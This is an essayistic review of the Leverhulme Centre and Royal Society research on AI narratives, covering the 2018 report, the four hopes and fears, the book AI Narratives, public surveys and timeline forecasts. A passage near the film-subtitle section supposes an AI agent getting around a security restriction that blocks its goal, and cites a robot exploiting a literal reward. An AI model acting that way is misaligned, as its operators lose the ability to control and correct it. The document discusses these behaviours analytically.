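# How stories about AI shape what the public believes: the Leverhulme Centre and Royal Society research

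## The AI Narratives project and the argument of its 2018 report

The AI Narratives project was a collaboration between the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, and the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences. In 2017 and 2018 its members studied how novels, films, journalism and science communication portray artificial intelligence (AI). They wanted to know whether those portrayals change what the public believes about AI, and whether those beliefs then change what governments, funders and researchers do. They defined an AI narrative as any fictional or non-fictional portrayal of a machine to which people ascribe intelligence, so the term covers portrayals of robots, androids and clockwork automata as well as software.

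People imagined intelligent machines long before they could build them. AI therefore arrives "pre-loaded with meaning", in the words of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and attracts media attention out of proportion to what it can do. The worry behind the project is that people with a mistaken picture of AI may hope for or fear the wrong things, and that politicians may follow public opinion.

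### From a public dialogue to four workshops

The idea came out of research on a narrower subject, machine learning, in which a computer learns from data instead of following a programmer's step-by-step instructions. For *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), which the Royal Society commissioned, Ipsos MORI interviewed 978 people in their homes across the UK in early 2016, then held weekend workshops in Birmingham and London and evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. *AI in the UK* (2018), a House of Lords committee report, cited the survey's finding that only 9% of respondents had heard of machine learning, although 89% knew of at least one of eight applications. In the workshops, people often took the term to mean robots that learn.

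That first picture fits the project's premise better than what the same people did next. Given examples such as cancer screening, driverless cars and fraud detection, they judged each one by who wanted it and why, who would benefit, whether the job needed a machine, and whether they would lose human contact. They worried about losing work and about algorithms that pigeonhole people. Concrete information seems to have replaced the image of a robot fairly quickly, but the Royal Society had limited the exercise to current uses and those five to ten years off, which also steered the discussion away from science fiction.

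Seven people ran the project that followed and wrote it up: Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal, Sarah Dillon and Beth Singler from Cambridge, and Claire Craig, Jess Montgomery and Lindsay Taylor, who worked on science policy at the Royal Society. Between May 2017 and May 2018 they held four workshops for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, historians, anthropologists, journalists and policymakers. Participants in the first workshop traced the most prevalent stories and their history. At the second, a fortnight later, scientists who had lived through earlier public rows over technology described their experiences. The third, in July 2017, covered the role of the arts and media in AI's development. At the last, the team tried out its findings on journalists, artists and science communicators.

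The Royal Society published the project's report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, in December 2018. The report was peer reviewed, but it is a summary of expert discussion, and one of its four reviewers, Amanda Rees, had also spoken at the fourth workshop. The team limited it to the English-speaking West, with most attention to the UK, and stated that it "does not represent a systematic review". Its general statements about the public are often based on agreement among informed workshop participants.

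### Four claims and the evidence for each

The argument is easier to assess as four separate claims, because each can hold while the next one fails.

The team argues that prevalent AI stories favour humanoid machines and extreme outcomes, and are narrow in authorship and theme. It traces their history from the golden handmaids who serve the god Hephaestus in the *Iliad*, through *Frankenstein* (1818) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), to the *Terminator* films. *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" and depicted a robot rebellion. Fictional machines look human, the team says, because people treat themselves as the standard of intelligence, writers imagine machines doing human jobs, and film needs actors with bodies. The extremes fall into four hopes and four matching fears. The closest the team comes to quantitative evidence is an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented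 at the first workshop, which identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI.

The team acknowledges exceptions. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", humanity depends on a single distributed system, and in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent distributed Minds govern society. The claim must therefore be about which stories prevail, which nobody on the project had measured. The Royal Society report lists a study of ten years of media coverage as work still to be done.

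The team argued that these stories are far from what the technology is or will soon be. It wrote that many of them concern things "decades if not centuries away from becoming a technological reality", but cited no forecast to support this. Its claim about the present was easy to defend in 2018, when the AI that people encountered recommended films and recognised speech.

The claim that these stories change what people believe or feel about AI rests on an inference. The team reasoned that because the public knows little of the science, its expectations must come from experience of existing products and from prevalent stories. The team cites *AI in the UK* in support. Many witnesses to that inquiry did blame Hollywood and sensational reporting for an unduly negative public view, and Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* testified that putting "robots" or "artificial intelligence" in a headline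 doubles the clicks. But much of this testimony came from people with a stake in how the public sees AI, and some came from the project's own circle. Will Slocombe, whose submission the committee cites on the point about Hollywood, had spoken at the first workshop. Other witnesses blamed scientists who exaggerate AI's potential in order to win grants. Testimony of this kind cannot distinguish people who fear AI because of films from people who fear it for other reasons.

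The team argued that the resulting beliefs alter research, funding, adoption or regulation, through either false hopes or false fears. False hopes create expectations that engineers cannot meet, and developers add to them by over-promising. When the technology falls short, the public loses confidence in it and its advocates. Meanwhile, funders may have put large sums into whatever the stories made prominent, at the expense of other fields. False fears draw debate towards implausible humanoid machines and away from existing problems that are harder to dramatise, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. They may also lead people to turn down technology that would have helped them.

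The report's reasoning about regulation is loose. False hopes might lead governments to leave a sector alone, which might then grow too slowly or too fast. False fears might lead to over-regulation, or to time wasted on unnecessary rules. Policymakers might believe the stories themselves or simply be responding to voters who do. All of this could happen, but a claim that allows for so many outcomes is very hard to test, and the team's evidence for it comes almost entirely from analogy.

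### Nuclear power, modified crops and climate change

The analogies are three case studies, drawn from the recollections of scientists and practitioners at the second workshop.

Nuclear power shows the danger of inflated hopes. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting the phrase decades later. The technology progressed more slowly than its supporters expected, which affected public and private investment. The comparison fits AI fairly well, and AI's own history has a closer precedent. After the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s disappointed their backers, the US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding by a third between 1987 and 1989, as *AI in the UK* recounts. In both cases, though, officials and experts made the damaging promises, and novelists had little to do with them.

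Nuclear power is a poor comparison for AI when it comes to public fear, as the team partly admits. Fear of nuclear technology followed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, then accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. No storyteller could have persuaded people to disregard those events. AI had no comparable record in 2018.

In the nuclear case, some workshop participants thought that the fears had partly helped, because they pushed people in the field to build safety into their working culture. The team agreed and listed as a lesson that extreme fear can get people to consider safety early. This weakens the warning about false fears more than the Royal Society report acknowledges. Engineers who take precautions early do so before anyone knows which fears will turn out to be false, so a campaign to correct exaggerated fear could also remove some of the fear that prompts those precautions.

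Several witnesses in *AI in the UK* feared that AI would meet the same hostility as genetically modified (GM) crops. Supporters of GM had promised vitamin-enriched rice and drought-tolerant plants, but opponents asked who owned the seeds and who would profit, and the crops became a "lightning rod" for anger about globalisation and corporate power. This is the strongest of the three analogies, because a few large companies dominate AI too and people in Ipsos MORI's workshops had asked the same questions about motive and benefit. But it doesn't fit well with the rest of the argument. If people object to a technology because of who controls it, a more accurate picture of how it works will not change their minds, and it isn't obvious that it should. The team warned that such concerns can draw debate away from a technology's "actual risks and benefits", but who controls AI seems to be one of its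 actual risks.

In the climate case, scientists' words for uncertainty mean different things to different audiences, and harms that lie decades ahead leave people feeling powerless or uninterested. The lesson about language applies readily to AI, but the lesson about distant harms weighs against the report's main worry. The public cared too little about climate change, a remote danger that the science supported, and vivid stories might have helped.

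All three studies deal with non-fictional narratives, a limit the team states but gives little weight. They offer no evidence that a film or a novel changed opinion or policy. All three also concern famous controversies, and a fair test would include a technology that frightened people in fiction and then spread without controversy.

### Why the stories are so alike, and what to do

The team gave three kinds of reason for the narrow range. The social reason is the exclusion of women and people of colour, who have less access to training, money and platforms, so they write fewer of the influential stories and appear in fewer as protagonists. Familiar stereotypes, such as the white plastic android of stock photography, then persist and may affect who chooses to work in AI.

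The economic constraint is that film studios approve new films on the strength of old ones. The *Terminator* franchise, which began in 1984, had a sixth film due in 2019, and newspapers short of time and advertising reuse the same image. The team noted that one unconventional hit can also give financiers a new model to copy. The literary constraint is that stories need conflict. A world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot, so stories favour catastrophe regardless of what their writers think about technology. This last point seems right, and it limits what the remedies can achieve, since no amount of funding or diversity would remove the need for conflict.

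The report's remedies are modest. Communicators should convey how confident scientists are about each application and time span. They could borrow images from ant colonies, octopuses or human organisations to suggest an intelligence without a human body, or write about the ordinary places where AI already works. Funders should pay for public dialogue and train researchers to take part in it. In a December 2017 post for the Royal Society, the policy adviser Susannah Odell had also made what was probably the most demanding suggestion, asking for communicators who do not stand to benefit personally from the technology.

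The team wrote that controlling public narratives is "neither achievable nor desirable". Eight months earlier, the Lords committee had similarly concluded that government should not intervene directly in how journalists report on AI, or try to promote an entirely positive picture. The Royal Society's announcement of the work is in some tension with this view. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) opens by calling for more diverse portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". Confidence is a different goal from a well-founded debate. Witnesses had told the Lords that some applications of AI would not deserve trust, and a public that understood those applications would presumably have less confidence in them.

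The University of Cambridge's *AI narratives* page credits the project with alerting policymakers and industrial partners to the influence of stories, and lists Boeing and UNESCO among its collaborators. This is evidence that institutions found the argument persuasive, but it doesn't show whether stories have the effects the project describes.

### How far away was advanced AI?

The most checkable statement in the Royal Society report is its timescale of "decades if not centuries". In the climate case study, the team similarly wrote that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, "if it is ever possible at all".

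This was close to the conventional view at the time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast, as summarized in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), gave even odds of this happening within 45 years of 2016, or by about 2061. A survey from late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave even odds of a similar milestone by 2060. The 2018 report's "decades" therefore matched what the field believed, but "centuries" was much slower than the median forecast, and the report did not mention that such machines might arrive much sooner than the median.

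In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the even-odds date for the same milestone fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one, and researchers gave a 10% chance of reaching it by 2027. By November 2026 some forecasters expected much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would likely arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. The biggest influence on their forecasts was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with perhaps four-fifths of the acceleration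 due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

Other experts still expect later dates. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports on a panel of experts and practised forecasters surveyed in April and May 2026. Their median date was 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Some of the gap may come from how the questions define the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a case in which experts' median answers differed by more than 69 years between two definitions.

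If the panel is right, the report's estimate of "decades" still holds. But shorter forecasts deserve much more weight than they would have in 2018, because forecasts of slow progress have done badly lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that practised forecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Either date, 2027 or 2050, would largely rule out "centuries", and the report's doubt about whether human-like AI is possible at all has aged worse than anything else in it.

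These forecasts support the report's claim about accuracy only in part. The stories are still wrong about AI's physical form, because the forecast systems are software that does research and office work, closer to Forster's machine than to the Terminator. But the capabilities they depict now look much less far-fetched than the report suggested. The phrase "false fears" is also harder to justify now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

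The team left false reassurance off its list of harms. "This is centuries away" is also an AI narrative by the project's definition, and policymakers can absorb it like any other. In February 2024, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, was still warning the government not to miss opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks" (Research Live, 2024).

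The worry that attention to catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on when more advanced AI arrives. Biased decisions and lost privacy harm people now, and newspapers have limited space. Researchers can test by experiment whether attention to catastrophe reduces concern about those harms, but nobody on the project had done so by 2018.

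## What the stories say: the four hopes and four fears, and the book AI Narratives

The 2018 report's claim that AI stories tend to be extreme draws on a classification by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two of the report's seven writers. They published the full classification in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, as *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They surveyed 300 works, both fiction and nonfiction, and sorted hopes and fears from them into four pairs. In each pair, the hope turns into the fear when people lose control of the thing they hoped for.

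| Hope | Fear | How the hope goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity | In pursuing a longer life, a person loses their identity and becomes more machine than human |
| Ease: machines do the work that people dislike | Obsolescence | Freedom from work becomes redundancy |
| Gratification: AI satisfies people's desires | Alienation | People prefer machines to one another |
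| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising | That power turns on the owners |

*Scary Robots*, a paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal on a UK survey, arranges the hopes in a sequence. People first want to stay alive and healthy, then to escape drudgery, then to enjoy the time they have gained, and finally to defend this pleasant life against others.

The scheme identifies recurring themes but doesn't measure how widely each circulates, since an obscure novel and a worldwide hit are equally good examples of a category. Biased decisions and loss of privacy, which the 2018 report treats as neglected problems, don't fit well into any of the pairs. The stories may neglect these harms, which would support the claim that the stories are narrow. Or the categories may leave them out, because the scheme starts from what individuals want for themselves.

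### How a hope turns into a fear

"Control" has several meanings in this scheme. In an uprising, the machine disobeys. In alienation, the harm comes from the machine doing exactly what its user asks. In obsolescence, an employer often gains ease and keeps control of the machine, while a worker who never controlled it loses a job. More obedient machines would make an uprising less likely, but they would not help that worker and might make alienation worse.

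In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, ease leads to obsolescence and then to uprising. The manager of a robot factory promises that robots will do all the work and make goods so cheap that nobody needs to labour. The robots do their jobs, which leaves people without a purpose. By the time the robots besiege the factory, people have stopped having children, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Prove You're Not a Robot* recounts. The robots then kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he still works with his hands.

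In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines built to serve people and guard them from harm follow their instructions so thoroughly that they forbid anything risky and leave people with nothing to do. People lose control of their lives even though the machines never rebel.

Cave and Dihal (2018) think hope and fear are linked by more than plot. In *The automaton chronicles*, an essay in *Nature*, they argue that people want machines "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". A servant that can do everything its owner can do needs intellect and agency, which also enable it to refuse. Dihal makes the same argument in a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, saying that the qualities that would let machines fulfil human hopes would also let them choose not to. This explains uprising stories well, but it explains the other pairs of hopes and fears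 less well, because a program that discovers life-extending drugs doesn't need a will of its own.

The history in the *Nature* essay also suggests that the paradox alone does not produce stories of revolt. Classical stories mostly expressed simple hopes, for a servant that always obeys or a soldier that never tires. Talos, a bronze giant in the *Argonautica*, patrols Crete and throws boulders at invaders but never turns on its masters. Suspicion grew in the medieval West after its craftsmen had lost the skill of making automata. The skill survived in Byzantium and the Arab world, so Westerners came to associate such machines with infidels. Later legends credited the scholars Roger Bacon and Albertus Magnus with bronze heads that could answer any question but were eventually destroyed. After Descartes died in 1650, a probably apocryphal story spread that he had replaced his dead daughter with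 a clockwork copy, which sailors threw overboard in horror.

In these legends people fear the machine because it is unnatural or because its maker has overreached. The full-scale robot revolt arrived with *R.U.R.* in 1920, after decades of factory work and in a period of revolution and mechanised war. Homer's audience had already imagined clever artificial servants, so the fear that they would rebel seems to have depended on what was happening in society.

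In *Why we like a good robot story* (Oxford University Press, 2020), Cave and Dihal explain the extremes differently. They point out that nobody expects a robot character to behave like a realistic human, so writers can make it a perfect lover or an unstoppable killer, roles that older storytellers gave to gods and demons. If this is right, stories about software without a body might be less extreme, and researchers could check that by comparing them with robot stories.

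### Servants and slaves in the 2020 book

Cave, Dihal and Sarah Dillon edited *AI Narratives: A History of Imaginative Thinking about Intelligent Machines* (2020), which grew out of the project's workshops. Its 16 chapters are in two parts, with seven running from Homer to modernism and nine on modern themes such as parenthood, cyberpunk and government. The editors argue that stories about intelligent machines form the background against which people develop AI and judge it (quoted in Henrickson's 2020 review). They relate this idea to the "sociotechnical imaginary", the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for a shared vision of the future that a society hopes to reach through science and technology. They also include visions that few people share, or that undermine institutions.

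Servitude connects more of the chapters than any other theme. In Henrickson's description, Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas find that Homer's golden handmaids are already artificial slaves, ranked above an oar and below a human being. E. R. Truitt finds that medieval writers imagined artificial intelligences that spy, guard borders and work for the powerful. In a chapter on female robots and sex robots, Kate Devlin and Olivia Belton argue that both fiction and real products have kept expectations of women harmfully narrow, which raises the question of whose gratification these machines serve.

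Dihal's chapter, *Enslaved Minds*, applies the theme to uprisings. She begins by observing that people who have lived in ease have done so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Giving a machine a mind raises a comparable ethical problem, which giving it muscle power does not. If human slaves were right to rebel, an intelligent machine might be too. Dihal reads *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels (2014–2016) against the history of slave revolts. She concludes that uprising stories are about people used as tools and have little to do with the technology.

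*R.U.R.* supports her argument. Čapek's word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour. The factory's managers insist that robots have no will, passions or soul, but occasionally a robot smashes whatever it is holding, or stands still and grinds its teeth. One manager calls this a production fault. Helena, a visitor who wants to free the robots, replies that it is their soul. Slaveholders had explained resistance much as the manager does. In 1851, for example, the American physician Samuel Cartwright described slaves' attempts to escape as a mental illness.

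The reading fits some other stories less well. *The Terminator* gives its audience no reason to sympathise with Skynet, the defence network that tries to exterminate humanity. More importantly, a story's origin doesn't determine whether its warning is sound. Čapek may have been thinking of exploited workers, but engineers may still build systems they can't reliably direct. Dihal's moral argument applies only to machines with minds, but people could lose control of a machine that has no inner life.

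Companies, like novelists, cast AI as a servant, and a World Economic Forum (2018) article traces the fear of rebellion partly to their marketing. They present AI as an end to drudgery, but many people assume that engineers are trying to build minds, and they expect a mind made to serve to want its freedom.

### Mind uploading and non-fiction

The most extravagant form of the hope for immortality is mind uploading, the idea of transferring a person's mind to a computer so that it can outlive the body. In *AI: Artificial Immortality and Narratives of Mind Uploading*, Cave (2020) compares how technologists and novelists treat it. The technologists, chiefly Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, promise boundless wish fulfilment in their non-fiction books. They assume that technology will keep improving exponentially and that the person survives the transfer.

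Novelists such as William Gibson, Greg Egan and Pat Cadigan question these promises. Cave groups their doubts into problems of identity (whether the uploaded mind is still the same person), stability (whether it would stay that person) and substrate (what it has to run on). He concludes that science fiction is an important place for criticising technologists' utopias.

This complicates the concern about fiction in the 2018 report, because here the novelists are the more careful writers. The two kinds of writing also overlap. Moravec's non-fiction book *Mind Children* uses a short story to explain how an upload would work, according to an essay published by the Wellcome Collection. Readers may take a story in such a book as a forecast, but they are less likely to read Egan's fiction that way.

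Cave's chapter strengthens Henrickson's complaint that the book pays too little attention to non-fiction. If technologists' books contain the boldest promises, a history based mostly on novels and films leaves out some of the most relevant material. According to Henrickson, Cave also argues that the technologists' narrative devices helped mind uploading win public support. Showing this would require evidence about readers, because a close reading can identify the devices but not their effect.

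### Counting the word "control"

Gabriel Recchia, whose computer analysis of film subtitles appears in the 2018 report, wrote the book's final chapter. He looked for the main characteristics of AI stories in English-language film and television. According to Henrickson, Recchia found that the word "control" was common in references to AI. Many of these uses express a fear that humans will lose control, or that the machine will lose control of itself.

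Cave and Dihal identified control as a theme by reading and classifying stories, so Recchia's count usefully supports their claim about what the stories contain. But subtitles record what characters say, so the analysis would miss a machine that takes over without anyone remarking on it. "Control" is also an ordinary word in films about spacecraft or the police, so the result is stronger evidence if the word is more common in talk of AI than in comparable scenes without AI. The two results are not fully independent either, because scholars of AI stories return to the same famous titles. Henrickson criticises the book for this, naming *Blade Runner* as an example that several chapters repeat. When chapters agree because they discuss the same film, their agreement is weaker evidence about AI stories in general.

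Two later studies examine film more systematically. Peiro (2025) combined computer text analysis with interpretation to study films about AI, and found them polarised by place, period and gender. In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) chose nine films from those with at least 200,000 votes on the film database IMDb, and linked the dystopian live-action ones with pessimism about technology. Nine films are too few to represent all cinema, but the vote threshold gives other researchers a reusable measure of audience size, which they need to make claims about which stories prevail.

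Recchia also compared the failures on screen with those of real systems. In films, circuits go haywire and robots rebel, whereas real systems are more likely to do what their instructions literally reward, as when a robot rewarded for keeping a pancake in the air as long as possible hurls it. Recchia thought popular depictions exaggerate implausible fears and miss real risks, along with some good plots that could be based on them.

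This is plausible as a description of films. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) similarly describes recent science fiction as slow, even reluctant, to reflect machine learning, although most of the AI now changing finance, medicine and policing uses it. Written fiction has handled literal obedience better. "With Folded Hands" is almost entirely about it, and Isaac Asimov wrote stories about robots whose built-in laws produce results nobody wanted. Dihal says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that if those laws "worked perfectly there would be no story".

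A misread instruction can also look much like a rebellion. Suppose an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, gets around a security restriction because it blocks the agent's goal. The agent is pursuing its instructions much as the pancake robot did, but its operators have lost control of it, and to them its behavior looks a lot like disobedience. Čapek's managers faced the same puzzle when they had to decide whether a robot that smashed things was faulty or unwilling. Recchia's word "implausible" suits machines that hate their makers or long for freedom, but not the broader fear that a capable machine will act against its owners' wishes.

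Henrickson's most substantial criticism concerns this gap. She finds that the book never deals adequately with the intellectual autonomy of machines. Its contributors keep measuring AI against people and treating its value as dependent on human control, so they largely restate the familiar picture of a superhuman slave. Megan Ward and Paul March-Russell are partial exceptions. Ward suggests that machines might be creative in their own way, and March-Russell acknowledges that fiction has left non-human consciousness unexplored. But the book contains little about systems that pursue a goal by unwelcome means without resentment or malfunction, which fit neither the image of a slave in revolt nor that of a faulty appliance.

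### Outside the English-speaking West

Cave and Dihal derived the four pairs from English-language Western stories, so the pairs may not hold elsewhere. Japan is the usual counterexample. In both *The Terminator* and the Japanese children's series *Doraemon*, which began in 1969, a robot travels back from the future. The Terminator comes to kill the mother of a resistance leader, while Doraemon, a robotic cat, comes to help a hapless schoolboy.

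The pairing compares a violent thriller for adults with a comedy for children. American cinema also has the friendly C-3PO of *Star Wars*, and Japan produced *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), in which a secret government program becomes conscious and demands asylum. To show a national difference, researchers would have to compare similar genres and account for how many people watched each work. Films also cross borders, so the stories a country produces may differ from the ones its people know best.

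To look beyond Anglophone stories, the Leverhulme Centre ran a successor project, Global AI Narratives, which held twenty workshops between 2018 and 2021. Cave and Dihal then edited *Imagining AI: How the World Sees Intelligent Machines* (2023), which groups its chapters by region and language. Bing Song writes on classical Chinese philosophy, Zhang Baichun and Tian Miao on ancient Chinese texts about mechanical devices, and Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White on Japanese robots with artificial emotions. Abeba Birhane's chapter, "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa", is about technology already in use, including digital lending.

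Birhane's subject is hard to place in the original scheme because the 2019 pairs describe people whose own hopes turn against them, and she writes about people on whom others impose a technology. A worker who loses a job so that an employer can have ease is in the same position. Identifying whose hope and whose fear each story describes would probably make the scheme work better in the English-speaking West too.

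Studying stories from more countries gives a fuller picture of what the stories contain, but it doesn't show what audiences do with them. Bode and colleagues (2024) observe in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that scholars have identified the kinds of stories people tell about intelligent machines but still know relatively little about whether those stories influence different publics. Even a direct reference to a story in an official document doesn't establish that the story had any influence. According to the University of Cambridge, Dihal found it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws. The reference shows that the Navy's writers knew the stories, but they might have reached the same conclusions without them, and reading more Asimov wouldn't show whether they would have.

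## What surveys of the public found, and whether science fiction viewers answer differently

The 2018 report inferred that stories influence people but did not measure the effect. Researchers can partly check this inference by surveying people about what they believe about AI and which stories they have heard, then testing whether those who watch more science fiction hold different views.

### Eight statements about AI

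The main evidence on the four hopes and four fears comes from a UK survey that Cave and colleagues published in 2019. They questioned 1,078 people through an online panel that the market research agency GfK ran for the BBC, and weighted the answers to match the population. The 15% who had never heard of AI, or weren't sure whether they had, got no further questions, so the results cover only people who knew the term.

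Those people first described AI in their own words. They then read a short definition of it and eight statements in random order, with no sign that the statements came in pairs. For each statement, they said whether they had heard it in the media or in conversation, and rated how they felt about it and how likely it was to come true on separate ten-point scales. Scores of 1 to 3 counted as "concerned" or "unlikely", and scores of 8 to 10 as "excited" or "likely".

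Each statement began "AI might", and the wording here is very close to what respondents read.

| Narrative | "AI might …" | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | make us rely too much on machines and replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Ease | make our day-to-day lives easier, as computers could do more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
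| Uprising | enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Dominance | help strengthen our military power because it could provide smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Alienation | cater to all our desires so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality | revolutionise medicine, treatment and drugs so that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
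| Gratification | become the perfect friend, always there to listen and ready to meet our every desire | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Inhumanity | enhance our bodies so much that we become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Cave and Dihal had classed dominance and gratification as hopes, but dominance worried twice as many people as it excited, and gratification nearly three times as many. No statement seemed likely to a majority, although more people thought ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising likely than unlikely.

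Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 42% mentioned computers doing something like thinking or learning, which was better than the researchers had expected. Another 25% mentioned robots. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety, including 36 people who wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

Most respondents (61.8%) also felt unable to influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or politicians who never listen, some thought nobody could stop the technology, and some said they were too old or not clever enough. This feeling was unrelated to which of the eight stories a person had heard.

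### Problems with the measurements

The uprising statement was that computers might become more powerful than people. Someone who expects brilliant but obedient machines could agree with that, so the 30% who thought it likely were not necessarily all predicting a revolt. The obsolescence statement was too broad. Cave and colleagues meant it to be about work and the alienation statement to be about relationships, but they mistakenly included relationships in both, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 51% who worried about obsolescence were worried about jobs.

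The scale is also a problem because it runs from concern to excitement, so a person who feels both strongly has to choose the middle, as does someone who feels little of either. For gratification, well over half of respondents were in neither the concerned nor the excited group. The average score was 6 out of 10, so the people in the middle must on the whole have leaned towards excitement. "More concerned than excited" is true of respondents with strong feelings about an AI friend, but may not be true of all respondents.

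Cave and colleagues saw some evidence that the public recognises the hopes and fears as pairs, because similar numbers of people had heard each half of a pair. This evidence is weak, since uprising and dominance are 14 percentage points apart, and immortality (19%) is closer to alienation (20%) than to its own partner, inhumanity (13%). Two ideas can also be equally well known without anyone connecting them. A better test would be whether the same people had heard both halves.

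Only 14 respondents, about 2% of those who described AI, mentioned fiction. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, possibly because its title repeats the term in the question, and two named *The Terminator*. The number is too small for conclusions, as Cave and colleagues note. Respondents were asked to describe AI, not to say where their ideas came from, and people can absorb an image from a film without thinking of the film later.

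One survey result, which the authors don't discuss, is awkward for the claim that stories influence what the public believes. Alienation worried 51% of respondents, but only 20% had heard the idea before, so at least 31% were worried by something they did not remember encountering. For inhumanity, the figure is at least 25%. Some of these people may have forgotten a story they once knew, but it seems likely that many read the statement, thought about it and disliked it. If so, much of the concern in the table is a reaction to the statements themselves, not to stories already in circulation.

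### The same stories in Bologna

*Minding the gap(s)* (Sartori and Bocca, 2022) surveyed people at the University of Bologna using reworded versions of the eight narratives. The 5,391 respondents were mostly students, and 77% were under 30, so they don't represent the Italian public. The reworded uprising statement was closer to the films, describing computers so powerful and autonomous that "they no longer need human control".

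In the Bologna survey, 90% of women and 81% of men were concerned about uprising, compared with 45% of respondents in the UK. Most of that gap probably comes from the questionnaire. In Bologna, the percentages concerned and excited add up to 100%, with no middle group, and the statement about uprising was worded more alarmingly. The ranking of the concerns is more informative than the percentages. In both surveys, ease worried the fewest people, and alienation ranked at or near the top.

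In the Bologna survey, concern about an AI uprising was almost as common among respondents with a degree in computing (83%) as among those with no training (88%), although the 2018 report treats fear of AI largely as a result of not understanding it. Training made more difference to whether people expected an uprising. Only 19% of the computing graduates thought one likely within 15 years, compared with 27% of the untrained. Even among people strongly in favour of developing AI further, 83% of women and 73% of men were concerned about an uprising. People can evidently be concerned about this scenario and still want the technology, so high concern in a poll doesn't show that the public would reject AI.

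Sartori and Bocca suggest that dark series such as *Black Mirror* may explain why their youngest respondents felt some of the fears more strongly. However, they did not ask respondents what they watched, and the youngest and oldest groups were only one percentage point apart on the fear of an AI uprising.

Comparing men and women gives a rough test of whether hearing these stories makes people afraid. In the UK, 48% of men had heard the idea of an AI uprising, compared with 39% of women, and Cave and colleagues point out that science fiction was long aimed at adolescent boys. In Bologna, however, women were more concerned than men about all eight scenarios, the opposite of what we would expect if exposure simply caused fear. This isn't decisive, because the two samples come from different countries.

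### Opinion in 2026

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC research centre ran in late September 2026. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which describes the risk that AI could escape control as "once the stuff of science fiction".

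These figures cannot be compared directly with the British ones from 2019, because the countries, questions and scales all differ. An American survey from spring 2020 is a better baseline. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) found that 49% of 1,222 respondents were optimistic about the future of AI and 20% were pessimistic. The wording also differs here, but opinion has very probably become more negative since then.

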